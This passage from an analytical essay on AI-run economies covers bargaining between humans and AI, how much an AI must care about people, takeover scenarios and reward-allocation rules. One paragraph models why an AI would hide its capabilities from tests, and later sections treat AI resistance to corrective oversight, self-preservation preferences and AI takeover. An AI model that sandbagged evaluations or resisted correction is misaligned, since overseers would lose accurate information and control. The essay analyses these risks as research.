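A slower shift would give nobody a reason to fight. If people's chance of winning fell by a few percentage points a year, the AI systems' yearly gain would be smaller than the losses a war would cause. Powell describes another model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that itself provides military strength. As long as each concession changes the odds only slightly, the declining state keeps conceding and never fights. People might hand over power stations and data centres in the same way, with good reason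 at every step, and end up just as weak as after a sudden change.

An ordinary contract would not solve the problem. Salib and Goldstein note that courts can't enforce an agreement between people and AI systems not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue.

In Mohseni's version, people can halt the transition instead of fighting, but halting can also be wasteful. In one of his examples, an AI that doesn't care about people goes from a capability of 2 to 100. People halt the transition in 65% of the situations he considers, even though some division of resources would have left both sides better off. If the AI could commit to giving people a future share, it would avoid these needless halts.

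Fearon points out that a rising state can make itself less threatening by giving up some of the sources of its strength, and that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. AI systems might similarly leave chip factories under human control, for example. But any such arrangement would have to hold against systems that might later outthink its designers. Its terms would also reflect each side's bargaining power when they agreed on it, so Mohseni recommends building it while people can still halt the transition.

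To use that power well, people have to know when to halt, and AI systems may hide how capable they are. If being allowed to continue is worth 10 to a highly capable system, and tests catch 30% of the systems that hide their ability, then hiding is worth 7 on average. The system will hide its ability if the disadvantages of doing so add up to less than 7. The same applies to systems that care about people, if they also value continuing and expect people to halt them. People could then not tell from test results which systems were dangerous or highly capable, except for the few that the tests caught. This result depends on highly capable systems being rare enough that people would go ahead after a reassuring test. Researchers have already gotten language models to underperform deliberately on such tests. Mohseni concludes that a decision to halt should not depend on measured capability alone.

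### Whether AI would still need people

Thompson concludes that a superintelligence would take everything only if it was impatient and people could neither punish it nor leave. Mohseni concludes that once AI no longer needs people and they can't seriously damage it, people will stay above the pre-AI baseline only if it cares about them. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. A ruler that taxed people down to half their former standard of living would fit both, although Thompson would count that as avoiding catastrophe and Mohseni would count it as a failure.

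Thompson and Mohseni disagree mainly about whether AI will go on needing people. Thompson assumes throughout that AI will want what people produce, and he defends this in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. He says an AI system would leave zinc production to people because its processing power would be worth more in interstellar engineering. In Mohseni's terms, this assumption keeps $\theta$ below 1.

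Mohseni replies that this is not enough, because what people add must also be worth more than the share they need. The worker in the earlier example has a comparative advantage but fails this test, because the worker's land and energy could run AI systems that do the work of ten people. Mohseni's argument is stronger here, since Thompson's footnote shows that human work has some value but doesn't show that it is worth more than the share people need.

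Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them, and that if it harmed them in other ways, such as through pollution, they might pay it to stop, though it is hard to see what they could pay with. An AI might also want zinc even if it had no use for zinc miners. Mohseni agrees that an AI that wanted nothing people have could leave them as well off as before, but points out that a system with an open-ended goal can always use more land and energy.

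Growth gives Thompson's side a better argument. If AI made resources a thousand times as productive when people used them, people would need only 0.1% of them to restore their baseline. Exchange could then in principle protect people until $\theta$ reached 0.999, which might take a very long time. But this depends on people's needs continuing to shrink, and technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs only so far. If $\theta$ did reach 1, giving people even 0.1% of resources would be a pure loss to an AI that cared nothing for them.

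Mohseni assumes, without proving, that AI will become independent of people as it becomes more capable. This would happen if AI could do all human work and robots could make and maintain computer hardware without people. But new tasks that only people can do might keep appearing. Biology offers some precedent for such independence. Nearly all complex cells depend on mitochondria, the structures that supply most of their energy, but the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do the one job it still needed them for. People still build and run the chip factories and power stations that AI systems depend on. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of that work still requires people, which would be a better guide to their leverage than another measure of what AI can do.

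Laws and treaties could protect people after they lost their leverage, but only if someone still enforced them. If the enforcer were another AI system, that protection would depend on how much the system cared about people. The alternative is a constraint built into the AI systems themselves, which Mohseni counts as a form of alignment.

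## How much AI systems would have to care about people

People would have nothing to bargain with under Amodei's suggestion. If the AI systems neither needed nor feared people, they would keep distributing resources to humans only as long as they cared about human welfare.

The model Mohseni uses for bargaining also gives a figure for how much care this takes. The payoff of an AI that needs nobody is

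$$(1-\alpha)\,\kappa(1-x)+\alpha\,(1-e^{-sx})$$

As before, $x$ is people's share of resources, $\kappa$ is the AI's output per unit of resources, and $s$ is the productivity of resources held by people. The AI's care for people, $\alpha$, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the AI cares only about its own output, which could be paperclips or mathematical proofs, and at 1 it cares only about what is good for people.

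### Where the threshold comes from

When an AI decides alone how much to give, keeping one more unit of resources lets it produce $\kappa$ more, which is worth $(1-\alpha)\kappa$ to it. Giving the unit away raises people's payoff by $u'$, which is worth $\alpha u'$ to it. People benefit less from each extra unit as their share grows, so the AI gives until the two values are equal.

People get back to the pre-AI baseline when their share reaches $1/s$. The AI must therefore still be willing to give at that point, which requires

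$$\alpha u' \ge (1-\alpha)\kappa, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha \ge \frac{\kappa}{\kappa+u'}$$

With $s=10$, people need a tenth of all resources, and $u'$ at that share is $10/e$, or about 3.7. The threshold is then 0.73 for an AI with $\kappa=10$, 0.96 for one with $\kappa=100$ and 0.996 for one with $\kappa=1{,}000$. An AI that can do more with a unit of resources gives up more by handing it over, so it has to care more about people to do so.

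An AI just below the threshold still gives something, but the amount falls quickly further below it. In the next table, $\kappa=100$ and people have only what the AI gives them.

| The AI's care (α) | People's share of resources | People's payoff (baseline 0.63) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.93 | 2.8% | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 6.4% | 0.47 |
| 0.965 | 10.1% | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 23% | 0.90 |

In the top row, the AI puts nine-tenths of the weight on human welfare but lets everyone starve. The first resources given to people would raise their welfare at a rate of 10 per unit, which the AI values at 9 per unit, but it values keeping those resources at 10 per unit.

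Taking the choice of amount away from the AI would not help much. Suppose it could give people either a tenth of all resources or nothing. Giving the tenth reduces its output by 10 units and raises people's payoff by 0.63, so it agrees only if $\alpha$ is above 0.94. Mohseni proves that no bargaining method can lower this threshold if the AI must also prefer the result to keeping everything.

The AI also has to care about how people actually fare, and training may give it care for something that is merely easy to measure. Mohseni considers an AI for which only a fraction $\psi$ of the thing it cares about depends on people's payoff. It behaves like an AI whose care is

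$$\frac{\alpha\psi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\psi}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.98 and $\psi$ is one half, this comes to 0.961. At $\kappa=100$ the threshold is 0.965, so an AI that seemed to care enough at 0.961 would leave people slightly below the baseline.

### What the number depends on

Mohseni warns that a value of $\alpha$ makes sense only for a particular choice of units, because it compares the AI's output with human welfare, and these have no natural common scale. A threshold of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that alignment must be 96% successful. If we measured people's payoff on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, nothing in the world would change, but $u'$ would rise from 3.7 to 368 and the threshold at $\kappa=100$ would fall from 0.96 to 0.21.

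The upward trend doesn't depend on the units. On the new scale, the threshold is 0.73 at $\kappa=1{,}000$ and 0.996 at $\kappa=100{,}000$. It approaches 1 on any fixed scale, as long as $\kappa$ grows without limit relative to $u'$. Mohseni calls this condition the premise of insatiable goals. It means that as an AI grows more capable, another unit of resources becomes more and more valuable to it compared with what the same unit would do for people at the baseline.

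The premise can fail if AI also makes resources more productive for people. The table below gives the threshold for three rates of improvement and, in brackets, the share of resources that people need.

| AI's output per unit (κ) | $s$ stays at 10 | $s$ grows tenfold when κ grows a hundredfold | $s$ grows as fast as κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 (10%) | 0.73 (10%) | 0.73 (10%) |
| 100 | 0.96 (10%) | 0.90 (3.2%) | 0.73 (1%) |
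| 1,000 | 0.996 (10%) | 0.96 (1%) | 0.73 (0.1%) |

In the right-hand column, the threshold stays the same when capability rises a hundredfold. In the middle column it still rises, even though the share of resources people need falls to a tenth of what it was. To keep the threshold from rising, people's needs have to shrink as fast as the AI finds new uses for resources, and Mohseni doubts that they can.

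The premise also makes a large difference in his simulations. He looked at cases where the AI hardly needs people, has most of the bargaining power and could hurt people badly if talks failed. In these cases, the median AI needs an $\alpha$ of 0.984 if the value of its goal grows with its capability, and only 0.511 if it doesn't.

### Whether an AI can have enough

The usual argument that AI systems would have insatiable goals is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both benefit from more energy and compute. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of opinion, reports that many people conclude from this that most goals of a superintelligence would require abundant resources, so at some point it would divert them from human use.

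This supports only half of the premise. It gives a reason to think that an AI could always use more resources, but not that each additional unit becomes more valuable to the AI as it grows more capable. Mohseni acknowledges that he has to assume the second claim separately.

Most people's wants have diminishing returns, so a second house matters less to them than the first, and a tenth hardly matters. But only some kinds of diminishing returns keep the threshold low. If an AI's output grows with the square root of its resources, each unit adds less than the one before. Yet with $s=10$, the threshold is still 0.93 at $\kappa=100$ and 0.993 at $\kappa=1{,}000$, because greater capability multiplies what every unit adds.

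The result is very different if the AI values additional output less as it gets more. Suppose every doubling of its output is worth the same to it, whether it starts from ten paperclips or ten trillion. A more capable AI then gets more paperclips from each unit of resources but values each one less. These two effects cancel, so the threshold is 0.23 at every level of capability.

Nobody knows which kind of goal very capable AI systems will have. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says some existing models may have preferences that are easy to satisfy, such as not being retired or keeping a public voice through a blog. It argues that developers could reduce some risks by satisfying these preferences. But it also warns that there would still be a high risk of such AI systems taking control once they were vastly more powerful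 than humanity, and that satisfying the easy preferences might leave more ambitious ones driving their behaviour.

An AI with a small goal can still have a use for more resources. An AI that only wanted to keep one museum open forever could build a second power supply, then a third, then defences against asteroids. Each precaution would add less safety than the last, so an AI that also cared even slightly about people might soon prefer to spend its resources on them. An AI that didn't care about people at all would keep adding precautions or leave the resources unused.

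### When the gift is tiny

Some people think AI systems would provide for humanity because doing so would take almost none of their resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* examines this argument for AI systems that have seized power against their developers' intentions. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AI systems' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. They would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, including those in space. An extremely small amount of care could therefore be enough to stop the expansion from killing most people.

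Mohseni's formula can produce both this conclusion and his thresholds of 0.96 and above, although they seem to contradict each other. If people need a billionth of all resources, $s$ is a billion. The threshold is then only about 0.003 if $\kappa$ is a million, but 0.9996 if $\kappa$ is a trillion, because a billionth of what such an AI could produce is still an enormous amount of whatever it wants. For an AI that values every doubling equally, the threshold is about three billionths at any level of capability.

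Whether it is enough for AI systems to care slightly about people depends largely on what caring slightly means. A woman who cares slightly about animals and gives a thousandth of her income to a shelter may go on doing so after her income rises a hundredfold. Her neighbour may care slightly about the animals too, but he gives nothing because he always finds something he would rather buy, and a larger income only means he can afford more such things.

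Redwood Research mentions other cases in which slight care would not be enough. An impatient AI might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay. AI systems racing each other to expand might be unable to agree to slow down. Or an AI might never get around to such a low priority, as people and organisations often fail to do small, easy things unrelated to their main work.

The argument is also only about survival, which is less than Amodei suggests. An AI that cared very little about people might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, and everyone inside would count as a survivor. Redwood Research thinks that preserving the Earth would take more resources than the shelter, but probably still less than a billionth of the total. Neither outcome would guarantee anyone an income or a life as good as the one they had before AI.

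Mohseni replies that AI systems would not have a reason to support people just because doing so would take few resources. Redwood Research agrees. It expects that if AI systems had complete power and no motive of any kind to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industry.

Estimates differ on how likely AI systems are to care even a little about people. Redwood Research guesses that there is about an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 30% chance that they would have a fairly large one. These figures include motives other than care, such as payment by aliens who would like humanity to survive. A commenter puts the chance of even a small motive at no more than 10–15%. He argues that if training had gone well enough to produce real care for people, the AI systems would probably not have seized power, and that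 if it had gone badly, they would more likely care about some distorted imitation of people.

Both sets of numbers are guesses about AI systems that have already turned against their developers, so they may be too pessimistic for an arrangement in which people willingly hand over the decisions after years of experience with the allocators. But people might still hand those decisions to AI systems that only seem to care about them.

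### Being left alone

Another reason for optimism is that an AI with no need for people may not bother to harm them. Matthew Barnett, whose argument Mohseni takes up, thinks that as people lose influence, AI systems will find it easier to get rid of them but will also have less to gain from doing so. He compares people in that position to today's hunter-gatherers, who rarely stand in the way of anyone else's plans but would if they ran the world's major governments.

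*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) adds that artificial superintelligences could get energy and compute elsewhere, probably more easily in space in the long run. It points out that even selfish humans set aside vast areas of land for conservation. But people protect those areas because they care about wildlife or enjoy walking there, so the example better shows what a little care can do than what happens without any. Farmers cleared other forests even though they usually had nothing against the animals living there.

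As Mohseni points out, this protects people only from an AI that has no use for what they have. An AI with an insatiable goal could outbid them for land and energy without attacking anyone.

Barnett's argument gives AI systems a reason not to harm people, but no reason to provide for them. If AI systems did leave people alone and paid them nothing, people who still owned enough land and tools could go back to working for each other, as in Restrepo's zone without AI. A family that had sold its field years ago and lived on transfers could not.

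People may also want to be able to correct the AI systems they live under. Mohseni shows that this requires some care even if the AI's goal is easy to satisfy. Let $c$ be the weight people put on having control, as opposed to consumption, and let $\rho$ be the chance that they use full control to correct the AI. If the AI has otherwise achieved its goal completely, it accepts their control only if

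$$\alpha \ge \frac{\rho}{\rho+c}$$

With $c=0.5$, an AI needs an $\alpha$ of about 0.17 to accept oversight that corrects it 10% of the time, and 0.64 if oversight corrects it 90% of the time. More effective oversight threatens more of what the AI wants, so the AI has to care more about people to accept it. If people wanted the right to overrule Amodei's allocators, cheap and plentiful goods would not be enough to ensure that the allocators accepted this.

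### A mother and her baby

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, thinks people will survive only if AI systems care about them. He expects any AI that pursues goals to try to stay alive, and says of a superintelligence, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me" (Fortune, 2025). He thinks a baby controlling its mother is the only existing example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, so he wants developers to give AI systems something like maternal instincts.

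In a talk covered by BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*, Hinton said AI systems must "care more about us than they do about themselves". If this meant only that $\alpha$ had to be above one half, it would not be enough in the earlier example, where even an AI with an $\alpha$ of 0.9 gave people nothing.

But a mother usually feeds her baby before deciding what to do with the rest of her money. Mohseni's formula can't represent this priority because it adds the two payoffs, so enough paperclips can always outweigh a human need. An AI that treated people's baseline as a duty to meet before anything else would keep meeting it at any level of capability, as long as it had the resources. It could then pursue its own goal with whatever remained, which in a very large economy could be nearly everything. This kind of care would fit Amodei's suggestion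 better than an $\alpha$ of 0.996, though the duty would have to include more than food.

Hinton also considers what happens if an AI can rewrite its own code. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he said that a mother may long to sleep when her baby cries, but wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, since she knows the baby would suffer. An AI that cared about people would likewise judge changes to itself by its present values, and would refuse any that made it neglect people. This is a good argument about changes an AI makes deliberately and understands, but it applies less well to changes whose effects the AI fails to foresee.

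Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher and longtime friend of Hinton's, called the comparison "the wrong way to frame it", according to ABC 17 News. There is also a practical difficulty, because developers would have to produce in a machine the equivalent of instincts that mothers already have. As IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes, researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligence put human safety first.

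## How AI systems would decide what to reward in people

An AI system that cared enough about people to support them would still have to decide how much to give each person and for what. Amodei says only that its judgement would ultimately derive from human values. Somebody would still have to choose whose values count, combine them where they conflict, and use the result to set each person's payment.

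### Whose values

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried the first two steps on a small scale. They simulated a citizens' assembly, a group drawn by lot to represent a population, using profiles of citizens from US census data. They then collected the simulated citizens' preferences and rewrote a language model's political preferences to match. The model became less politically biased, even in situations that the rewriting had not covered.

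Simulating citizens costs much less than surveying people. But a simulated citizen's answers are a model's predictions of what such a person would think, so any errors in them get counted as people's values. Simulations based on one country's census data also leave out everyone who lives elsewhere. An AI-run economy that supported the whole world would need a rule for whether everyone's values count equally, including the values of people who think others' values should not count equally.

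Amodei suggests that AI could help citizens find common ground by gathering their opinions and looking for compromises. He also thinks that basic intuitions about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy are hard to argue with. He is probably right about that, but people who all want fairness can still disagree about how money should be distributed.

### Three people and three rules

Suppose the allocators have $9,000 a month for three people. Mira needs $2,500 for a decent life. Oskar needs $5,000 because he has an illness that requires expensive care. Tess is healthy and shares a house, so she can manage on $1,500. All three do things that their neighbours value, such as coaching children or repairing bicycles. Mira does this for 4 hours a week, Oskar for 14 and Tess for 18.

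| Reward rule | Mira | Oskar | Tess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| According to need | $2,500 | $5,000 | $1,500 |
| According to contribution (hours) | $1,000 | $3,500 | $4,500 |

Paying by contribution gives Tess three times as much as paying by need, although nothing about her has changed. Equal shares leave Oskar $2,000 short of what a decent life costs, and paying by contribution leaves him and Mira each $1,500 short. Many people would still call either rule fair.

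Mira, Tess and Oskar could vote, each for whichever rule pays them more. Equal shares would beat need by two votes to one, with Mira and Tess in favour. Need would beat contribution with votes from Mira and Oskar, and contribution would beat equal shares with votes from Oskar and Tess. Each rule loses to one of the others, so if they vote on two rules first and then put the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the outcome.

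The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. His theorem is about methods that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking, whatever the individual rankings are. It says that no such method can always give a consistent collective ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
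- The collective order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Greater intelligence would not help an AI allocator here, since the theorem rules out every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of.

People can still agree on a reward rule in some cases, despite Arrow's theorem. If they were voting only on the size of a basic payment, and each person liked an amount less the further it was from their favourite, the middle favourite would beat every other amount. The theorem also applies only to methods that use only rankings. An allocator could instead compare how much an extra $100 matters to Oskar and to Tess.

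But comparing people in this way requires its own value judgement. If the allocator adds up the dollars by which people fall short of their needs, the total is $0 under payment by need, $2,000 under equal shares and $3,000 under payment by contribution. The ranking is clear only because counting shortfalls assumes that need is what matters. An allocator that counted unpaid hours of useful work would choose payment by contribution just as clearly.

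Governments already make such comparisons about life and death. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) gives two examples. The US Environmental Protection Agency prices a risk to life by what people would pay to avoid similar risks, while Britain's National Health Service values each year of life gained, weighted by its quality. If every life has the same price, saving a 25-year-old woman is worth the same as saving a 75-year-old man. If she has 60 good years ahead and he has 10, counting years makes saving her worth six times as much. Both methods are based on human values, but an allocator choosing between two treatments could not use both.

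### Rules that AI systems have learned

Researchers have also let AI systems find a rule by trial and error. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues simulated a small world in which AI agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses to earn money. The agents had different skills, and working cost them effort. Another AI system acted as a planner, setting tax rates for different income brackets and dividing the revenue equally among the agents. Its goal was to maximise

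$$\text{equality}\times\text{productivity}$$

Here equality is 1 if everyone has the same income and 0 if one agent has everything. The planner's taxes scored 16% higher than the best alternative the researchers tried, a formula based on the work of the economist Emmanuel Saez.

Some of the agents learned to lower their total tax bill by alternating between high and low incomes from one tax period to the next, though nobody had programmed them to do this.

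The planner found a good way to reach a goal that people had chosen, which was to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. A society with an equality of 0.5 that produces 100 scores 50, while one with an equality of 0.8 that produces 70 scores 56. If the researchers had squared productivity before multiplying, the first society would have scored higher, and the planner would have learned to favour it.

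In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, used votes to set the goal instead. Groups of four people played an online game in which each player received some coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players.

Players started with unequal amounts, so it mattered what the rule counted as a contribution. For example, if one player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while the other three have 2 coins each and put in everything, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

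| What the rule rewards | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal split) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Koster and colleagues recorded people playing under various rules and trained simulated players to play and vote as these people did. They then trained an AI system to design a rule that would win the simulated players' votes. The learned rule mainly rewarded people for the fraction of their own coins they contributed, and gave very little to anyone who contributed less than about half. A majority of new players preferred this rule to each of the three in the table after trying both.

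This is about as close as any experiment has come to Amodei's suggestion, since the AI system learned from people what they wanted it to reward, and other people then approved of the result. But they approved of it in a short game with small stakes. Koster and colleagues also warn that a rule designed to win majorities can neglect a minority. In a country with a million people like Mira and a thousand like Oskar, the popular rule might not pay for Oskar's care. Koster and colleagues stress that they are not arguing for government by AI. Their players could vote against the learned rule, but Amodei's sentence doesn't include any way for people to vote against an allocator's rule.

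### How language models divide things

The planners in those experiments had information only about their own small worlds. A future allocator might be built more like a language model, which acquires standards of fairness from its training without anyone specifying them. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compared four models from 2024 with people on ten problems from an earlier experiment. Each problem involved dividing several items, and sometimes money, among a few individuals who valued the items differently. Each model answered every problem 100 times.

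Hosseini and Khanna give an example of how even a small problem can involve many kinds of fairness. Alma values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and Bo values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Alma gets | Bo gets | Value to Alma and Bo | Argument for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 3 | Item 1 | 35 and 35 | Exactly equal |
| Item 1 | Item 2 | 45 and 40 | Neither would rather have what the other got |
| Item 1 | Items 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | The worse-off person gets as much as possible |
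| Items 1 and 3 | Item 2 | 80 and 40 | Highest total |

The first two divisions waste an item. People often accept this for the sake of equality. In a problem with only one exactly equal division, 32.6% of people chose it, more than chose any other. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 never did. The models more often produced divisions that were efficient or left nobody envious, even if one person got much more than another.

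The models also made little use of money to even things out. In one problem, three people could each get an item, which they valued at 45, 40 and 45, and there were 5 units of money to hand out. Giving all 5 to the person with 40 brings everyone to 45. Of the human participants, 55.1% did this. GPT-4o did it in 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%, while the other two models never did.

The results changed when Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a list of finished divisions to choose from. GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude usually picked it. Gemini and Llama still hardly ever did. Two of the models apparently preferred a result that they almost never produced. Judging by their explanations, this may be because they tended to hand out items one at a time to whoever valued them most, which seldom ends in equality. They also made logical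 errors, and their answers could change with the order in which the prompt listed the people or the items.

The experiment therefore measured skill as well as values. Models have become much better at reasoning since 2024, so current ones would probably find the equal division more often, but they wouldn't necessarily choose it. If people tested an allocator by having it pick from a list of distributions, and approved it because its picks were sensible, they might get quite different distributions once it had to work out millions of payments itself.

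It is also unclear what matching human values would mean. In the problem where 32.6% of people chose the equal division, the rest chose something else. A model could reproduce that spread only by giving different answers to the same problem, and few people would accept an allocator that paid Oskar according to his needs one month and his hours the next.

### What a life is worth to a model

Mazeika and colleagues looked for values that models don't state openly. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawn from a set of 500, and presented each pair in both orders. They then gave each outcome a score such that a model usually chose the higher-scoring one.

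To compare lives, they varied both the country and the number of people. For each country, they fitted the score of $N$ lives as

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

One life in Japan is then worth as much as $N$ lives in the United States when

$$N = e^{(b_{\text{Japan}}-b_{\text{US}})/a_{\text{US}}}$$

For GPT-4o, $N$ was about 10, though the model might deny favouring any nationality if asked directly. In the formula, a ratio of 10 requires the difference between the two $b$ terms to be 2.3 times $a_{\text{US}}$. Half that difference would give a ratio of only about 3.2, so moderate errors in the scores can produce large errors in the exchange rate.

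An allocator with such a bias could apply it across millions of small decisions about medicine or housing without ever stating it. Replacing the allocator with another model might not help, because Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar preferences. They suspect overlapping training data is the cause.

Critics doubt that the exchange rates reflect such definite preferences. One reworded the question and found much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions in GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. Another objects that a curve fitted to many short answers is weak evidence that a model would give up ten lives for one. A model that is nearly indifferent may also choose an option because of its position in the question. The most serious objection comes from one of the study's researchers, who says that the exchange rates move much closer to 1 when models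 reason before they answer. An allocator would presumably reason before deciding who gets an operation, but it might not before every small payment.

Later tests have not settled the matter. The blogger Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, tested newer models and found only one that valued lives roughly equally across race and sex, but the method was similar, so most of the same objections apply. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven models on religions, animals, countries and policies. Scores fitted to some of a model's choices correctly predicted 94.4% of its other choices on average, and never less than 88.9%. The rankings are therefore stable when the questions take this form, but this does not show whether they also guide what a model does.

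An allocator has to pay definite amounts, so a stable ranking is not enough. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines whether models' average numerical judgements could all come from one stable set of dollar values, and concludes that they could not. Amounts can conflict even when the ranking is stable. For example, a model might always rank coaching above gardening and gardening above painting. It might value an hour of coaching at $20 more than an hour of gardening, and an hour of gardening at $30 more than an hour of painting. Coaching should then be worth $50 more than painting, but the model might answer $80 when asked to compare the two directly. A coach's pay would then depend on which comparison the allocator used. A model that passed a test for this kind of consistency could still be inconsistent on items or questions outside the test.

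### What people do when conduct pays

People would start adapting to the reward rule as soon as they knew what it was. According to Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975, a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it to control people. For example, the allocators might notice that elderly people who get more visitors are less lonely, and so decide to pay $20 a visit. A visitor who stayed for an hour would earn $20, while one who moved on every six minutes would earn $200 in the same time. Visits could rise tenfold while elderly people spent less time in company.

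AI allocators might handle this better than governments. Amodei thinks AI may be the first technology that can make "broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way". He is writing about courts, but an allocator with this ability could judge whether a visit was kind instead of whether it took place, which would make the six-minute trick much less profitable.

However, if a judgement is repeatable, people can practise getting a high score. Using a similar model at home, a visitor could test a thousand descriptions of the same afternoon and submit the one that scored highest. She would also find out if changing the order of the names changed the score, as it did in Hosseini and Khanna's experiment. The allocator could instead watch the visit through a camera or ask the old man about it, but the visitor could offer him a share of the money.

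Attaching a price to conduct can also change how people think about it. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes an experiment in ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy, and it stayed high after the centres abolished the fine. The experiment was small and tested fines rather than rewards, but the lasting effect is worrying. People who came to see visiting as paid work might not go back to doing it for free if the allocators later changed the rule.

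Better measurement would reduce the gaming, but it would also give the allocators more power over how people live. An employer can tell a bookkeeper what to do for eight hours a day, and she can leave for another employer. An allocator that rewarded good parenting, learning and friendliness would also judge what she does in the evenings and on weekends, and she might have no other source of income.

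The allocator's power over Mira depends on how much of her income it can withhold. If she gets $2,500 whatever she does and can earn another $500 for approved conduct, she can ignore the allocator and still live decently. If all $3,000 depends on approval, she could lose her home. She might then avoid anything that could count against her, such as joining a group that wanted to replace the allocator, even if the allocator never threatened her or wanted to control her.

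This would also damage the evidence that the allocators rely on. If they update the reward rule by observing what people say and do, and people say and do what the rule rewards, the allocators will find that nearly everyone agrees with them. The rule could then drift far from what people would otherwise have wanted while the data continued to support it.

Ruan proposes a broader standard that would be harder to game. Under it, something has value if it makes a lasting difference to people's ability to live well, and a large gain in one respect can't always make up for a serious loss in another. For example, a higher income would not justify ruining someone's health. Ruan developed the theory for judging institutions and investments, and proposes that people decide whose benefit to count, what thresholds to use and what period to consider before measuring anything.

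Ruan counts only the difference that something makes compared with what would have happened anyway. If AI systems paid individuals by this rule, a father who loves reading to his children would earn nothing for it, while one who would stop without the money would get paid, so fathers would soon learn to seem reluctant.

### Whuffie

In Amodei's other candidate, an economy that runs on Whuffie points, people do the judging. In Doctorow's 2003 novel, technology has largely abolished death and scarcity, and Whuffie is a running score of how much other people respect you. Anyone can look it up through a brain implant, and people with high scores get the best of whatever is still scarce. Groups of enthusiasts run the attractions at Disney World and compete for the public's esteem. The narrator loses most of his Whuffie after sabotaging a rival group, and with it the favours he used to take for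 granted.

The narrator praises this currency for capturing what money was really for, since respected people did not starve even when they were broke, and wealth could not protect people who were hated. Another attraction is that nobody has to define good conduct, because the score comes directly from millions of people's opinions.

But people can only admire what they have noticed. Suppose two singers write equally good songs, and one listener in ten likes each song enough to add a point to the singer's score. A singer with 10,000 followers gains 1,000 points, while one with 100 followers gains 10, and the gap will probably be wider next time. Oskar, who is often too ill to go out, might do 14 hours of useful work at home without anyone noticing.

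People could also game the score by praising each other, or gang up to ruin somebody they disliked. Doctorow anticipates part of this with "left-handed Whuffie", the respect that people earn from those who share few of their opinions. Fifty friends who praised each other all day would gain hardly any of it. But they could pretend to disagree, and real outsiders might still reward fame. Doctorow has since become a critic of the idea, and in 2016 he published a column titled *Wealth Inequality Is Even Worse in Reputation Economies*.

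An AI allocator could correct for popularity by noticing Oskar's work and paying the two singers equally. It could do this only by using its own judgement instead of the public's, which would put the power that Whuffie spreads among millions of people back in one place. A bad score would also matter much more to someone living on transfers than it does in the novel, where technology already provides the necessities.

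### Paying for need

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, would start with those necessities. They belong to a school of economists who think rich countries should stop pursuing growth. They object that markets serve whoever can pay and respond to wants that advertising has helped to create. They suggest that with AGI, societies might use universal public services to allocate resources by people's "genuine needs" instead of by price.

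They accept that planning an economy from the top has always been too difficult to compute, but think advanced AI might remove this obstacle and understand people's needs better than present institutions do. (More computing power alone would not overcome Hayek's objection to central planning.) In their proposal, AI systems would work out the options, and people would discuss them and decide by direct democracy. This differs greatly from Amodei's suggestion, in which the AI systems would make the judgement.

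In the example of Mira, Oskar and Tess, payment by need is the only rule that lets all three live decently. But the example took their needs as given. Suppose Oskar's $5,000 includes $300 a month to visit his brother abroad. An AI system might know exactly how the visits affect his blood pressure and mood and still be unable to tell whether they are a need or a luxury, because that depends on what we think people owe each other. If the public decides by vote, people with rare needs have to rely on the sympathy of people who don't share them.

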